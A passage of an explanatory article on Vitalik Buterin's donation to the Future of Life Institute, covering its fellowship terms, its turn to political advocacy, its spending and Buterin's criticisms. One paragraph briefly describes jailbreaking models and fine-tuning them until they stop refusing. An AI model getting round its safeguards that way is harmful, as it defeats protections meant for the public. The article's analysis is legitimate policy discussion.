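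A former fellow earning $400,000 would owe $200,000 a year in donations, calculated before tax. The two-year limit applies to when the job begins, and FLI's wording sets no end date for the donations. Fellows who join a company's safety team are not exempt, because FLI considers even that move "a net negative for humanity". By contrast, in the 2021 podcast Tegmark mentioned companies as well as universities as places where fellows might go on to train others. The terms FLI published in July 2022 did not include the donation condition.

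The condition could keep researchers independent of the companies whose systems they study. It could also discourage good applicants, since the companies it names employ many safety researchers and have the most advanced models. Application numbers might show whether it has discouraged people from applying, but FLI has not published them for recent rounds.

Both technical fellowships still carry Buterin's name, although FLI's headings now call them "Technical PhD Fellowships" and "Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships". A related PhD fellowship on US-China AI relations, which FLI launched in 2024, appears to have dropped his name. The University of Vienna advertised it as "The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in US-China AI governance collaboration", but FLI's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page has the same sentence without "Vitalik Buterin". That fellowship has five fellows and offers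 the same funding, but the page does not include the condition about AI companies.

None of the fellowships took applications in the fall of 2026. The Future of Life Institute describes this on its *Fellowships* page as a pause to "reassess its direction for the future" and gives no date for reopening the fellowships.

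## What Buterin expected and what FLI was free to do

FLI did not need Buterin's permission to pause the fellowships or to take his name off one of them. It calls his gift unconditional, and he does not seem to dispute that. But in a long post on X on 13 March 2026, he objected that FLI had changed its approach after he gave it the money, and that the new approach could backfire.

### What "unconditional" means

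FLI seems to use "unconditional gift" to mean a donation with no terms, which the recipient may spend on any of its purposes. A restricted gift must be spent on a particular purpose or held until a particular time. If someone gives a charity $1 million on the condition that it buys malaria nets, and it buys television advertising instead, it has broken the terms, and in the US a state attorney general can take it to court. If the donor only expected the charity to buy nets, the charity can buy the advertising, and the donor can do little except complain or stop giving.

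A charity's appeal can also create a restriction if it asks for money for a specific purpose. FLI showed Buterin a plan before he gave, but a plan covering most of a charity's work would be a weak basis for a restriction.

Accountants use "unconditional" more narrowly. They call a gift conditional if the recipient must first meet some requirement and loses the money if it fails, so a gift can be unconditional and still restricted to one purpose. In its 2025 financial statements, the Future of Life Institute reported no donor restrictions on its net assets. This is only weak evidence about the 2021 gift, because FLI had just $4.3 million in net assets by 2025 and its accounting policy is to report a restricted gift as unrestricted if it meets the restriction in the same year. Buterin's complaint is better evidence, because Malwa went through his post in detail and reported no claim that FLI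 had broken any terms.

### A gift that made FLI independent of its donor

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes on its current *Finances* page that Buterin has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". The same words appear in an earlier version of the page, which FLI published with its 2024 spending. FLI's staff develop its policy positions, and its five directors check that these fit its mission. One director, Jaan Tallinn, has also donated to FLI, but FLI says that no other donor influences its positions.

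FLI credits Buterin's gift with helping to guarantee its independence. It did no fundraising in 2025 and got 99% of its revenue from the related Lightcone Foundation, so Buterin had no further funding to withhold. According to Malwa, he shared his concerns with FLI on "several occasions" before he went public, but FLI apparently did not change its approach.

CryptoRelief, the Indian relief fund, received a similar number of tokens. Malwa reports that it spent part of its money on medical infrastructure in India and part on Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative. Buterin therefore regained some say over the money he gave to CryptoRelief, but not over the money he gave to FLI.

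### The roadmap and the $10–25 million

Buterin wrote the post because people kept bringing up his donation when they discussed FLI's policies. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* quotes its opening lines, where he mentions posts "connecting me to various policy actions that they take".

Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes Buterin's description of the "comprehensive roadmap" that had attracted him to FLI. He says it covered peace and truth-finding as well as biological, nuclear and AI risks. Neither he nor FLI appears to have published the roadmap, but FLI's work in 2021 fits what he remembers. Three of the four aims of its $25 million program were about cooperation between countries. FLI also gave $3.25 million that year for "truth-finding tools", 27 times what it gave The Future Society for advocacy on the EU's AI Act.

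FLI has kept some of that breadth. In December 2026, its homepage still listed biotechnology and nuclear weapons as focus areas beside AI. But the text under the main heading was only about AI, and three of the four recent projects in the menu came under "Communications".

Buterin also wrote, almost five years later, that he had expected FLI to get only $10–25 million for the tokens because so few people were buying them. In June 2021 he had been less definite and had thought even $200 million possible. Still, a low guess was reasonable with so few buyers.

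The difference between $25 million and about $500 million greatly affected what FLI could become. $25 million would have lasted 53 years at FLI's 2020 rate of spending, but less than seven months at its 2025 rate. A donor who expects to give $25 million also has less reason to negotiate terms than one who expects to give $500 million. Yet Buterin knew by June 2021 that the sum might be very large. He had burned most of his tokens because he did not want to be "a locus of power", but he risked giving a small charity that kind of power by donating so many of the others to it with no terms.

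### The turn to politics

According to Buterin, FLI then went through "an internal pivot" and made cultural and political action its primary method. The emphasis did change, but FLI had campaigned long before his donation. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons, and in 2018 it drafted a letter calling for laws against them. It also organised scientists' support for the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons.

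FLI may have lobbied the US Congress before the gift. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists the bills FLI named in its filings. One of them passed in December 2020, but FLI could have named it after it passed. Most of the bills fund government agencies or scientific research, so FLI's early lobbying was probably more about public money for science than about limits on AI.

FLI's later campaigns ask for much more. In March 2023, it published an open letter calling on AI developers to pause work for six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and on governments to step in if developers refused. In October 2025, it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public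 strongly supported it. In March 2026, FLI organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which repeats the call for a ban and adds mandatory safety testing and criminal liability for executives whose companies cause catastrophic harm.

FLI's spending also shows the shift, though less clearly. The share of its budget spent on media and outreach rose only from 11% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, because grants to other organisations grew even faster. Without grants, the share rose from about a fifth to 30%. Some grants also pay for advocacy, such as the money for Encode in 2024, so these figures probably understate how much of FLI's work is political.

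According to Buterin, FLI says it made the change because AI as capable as humans is coming quickly and someone has to counter the lobbying budgets of the big AI companies. FLI did not immediately reply to CoinDesk's request for comment on his post. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, had also said that "time is running out" when FLI published the superintelligence statement five months earlier. He said superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years.

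The companies' side certainly has more money for politics:

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| FLI's US lobbying, all filings through March 2026 | About $450,000 |
| FLI's media and outreach, 2025 | $5.8 million |
| FLI's total spending, 2025 | $46.2 million |
| Super PAC backed by AI investors and executives | $100 million |
| AI-related lobbying in Washington, 2025 | Almost $130 million |

The first figure comes from Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying filings, and the last from Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The $130 million covers everyone who paid for lobbying on AI, including groups that may want more regulation, but Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

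A super PAC is a US political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes one that supports AI-friendly politicians of both parties. FLI can't do the same for its own side, because US law forbids tax-exempt charities from campaigning for or against candidates. The super PAC helps explain why FLI spent more in 2025, but not why it first turned to politics, since FLI had published the pause letter more than two years earlier.

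### Whether the money distorts AI policy

In March 2024, two years before Buterin's post, Politico reported concerns that such a large gift could skew AI regulation and that FLI's proposals could favor large firms. Rules can do that unintentionally, because a company with thousands of employees can more easily pay for safety tests and lawyers than a start-up can.

FLI has no obvious financial motive to help the large firms. It takes no money from big technology companies or from any company trying to build human-level AI. It now names Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies whose money it would refuse, although Musk paid for its first research grants.

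FLI argued successfully that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-4. Google and Microsoft opposed FLI and lost, according to a separate Politico report summarised by NEWS.am. Some people worried that FLI was drawing attention to unlikely threats and away from more pressing ones, but most agreed that it had been effective in Brussels. The companies' opposition is good evidence that FLI doesn't work on behalf of big companies, though it doesn't settle whether the rules will be harder on their smaller competitors.

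The lobbying filings aren't much help in judging FLI's influence either, because they leave out its public campaigns, its grants to other advocacy groups and its work in Europe, where it seems to have had one of its clearest successes.

### How Buterin thinks it could go wrong

Buterin worries that large, well-funded political campaigns can end up solving problems "in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile" (quoted in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*). His example is preventing engineered pandemics. He says FLI's main approach is to build safeguards into AI models and the machines that make genetic material, so that they won't produce anything dangerous.

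He calls this fragile because people can jailbreak a model, wording a request so that it gets past the safeguards, or fine-tune it, training it further until it stops refusing. Fine-tuning is easiest with open models, which anyone can download and alter. If society relies on safeguards alone, each failure becomes an argument for banning open models. Buterin fears the next step is to help one "good-guy" company dominate the world and to stop everyone else from catching up. In his view this "VERY EASILY" backfires, because it makes enemies of everyone outside.

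Malwa reports that Buterin also argued that when governments restrict a dangerous technology, they always exempt their own national security agencies, which are often a source of the danger. He gave leaks from government laboratories as his example.

The first part of this argument is right that people get around safeguards. But a safeguard that stops most people is still useful alongside other defenses, so his point only counts against relying on safeguards alone. The last step does not describe what FLI asks for. Its proposed ban on superintelligence would apply to every company, and its fellowship terms discourage people from working at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI. Still, whoever enforced the ban in every country able to build superintelligence would need a great deal of power. His worry about exemptions also applies, since a ban that exempted military laboratories might only move the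 work there.

### What he would rather pay for

Buterin did praise FLI's recent research on how to keep AI from concentrating power. He was also "heartened" by *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which he said united conservatives, progressives and libertarians. Organisations endorsing the declaration include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the American Federation of Teachers. Individual endorsers include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

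Buterin praised the declaration's philosophy, which starts from keeping humans in charge, though he may not support every measure in the declaration. Since the declaration is cultural and political action, he can't object to all such action. He seems to object to campaigns that could leave a few companies or governments in control.

Buterin's own money goes mostly to a different approach, which he calls d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for several words, including "defensive" and "decentralisation". d/acc means speeding up technologies that make attacks harder, so that people are safer even if nobody can control who has powerful AI. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) gives secure hardware and pandemic detection as examples. CryptoPotato reports that he recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and related systems, a little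 less than FLI spent in 2025.

The disagreement depends partly on which danger people have in mind. Early detection of a new virus helps whether or not the person who made it had an AI model without safeguards. It helps much less if the danger is a superintelligent system that its makers can't control, which is what Aguirre fears. He said in 2025 that once people develop superintelligence, "the machines are going to be in charge". Someone who expects that will think better defenses are worthwhile but not enough, and want to stop companies from building the system.

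Buterin returned to the subject at the end of 2026, in an argument with the blogger Scott Alexander. EconoTimes reported his case against "Plan C" in *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* and, four days later, in *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*. Under this plan, a supposedly safe AI company would gain a decisive lead, halt its rivals worldwide, make AI safe in private and share the benefits afterwards. Buterin replied that if several companies tried this, each would see the others as a threat, which would lead to an arms race. He also doubted that people outside the company's home country would have any enforceable claim to the benefits.

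EconoTimes does not mention FLI in its report of 5 December, but Buterin and FLI hold similar views on this question. Alexander wants safety researchers to stay inside the leading companies and strengthen them, whereas FLI considers even joining a company's safety team harmful. Buterin and FLI disagree about what to do instead. FLI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, while Buterin wants public access to AI models, widely shared defenses and oversight across borders, so that no single company's lead is decisive.
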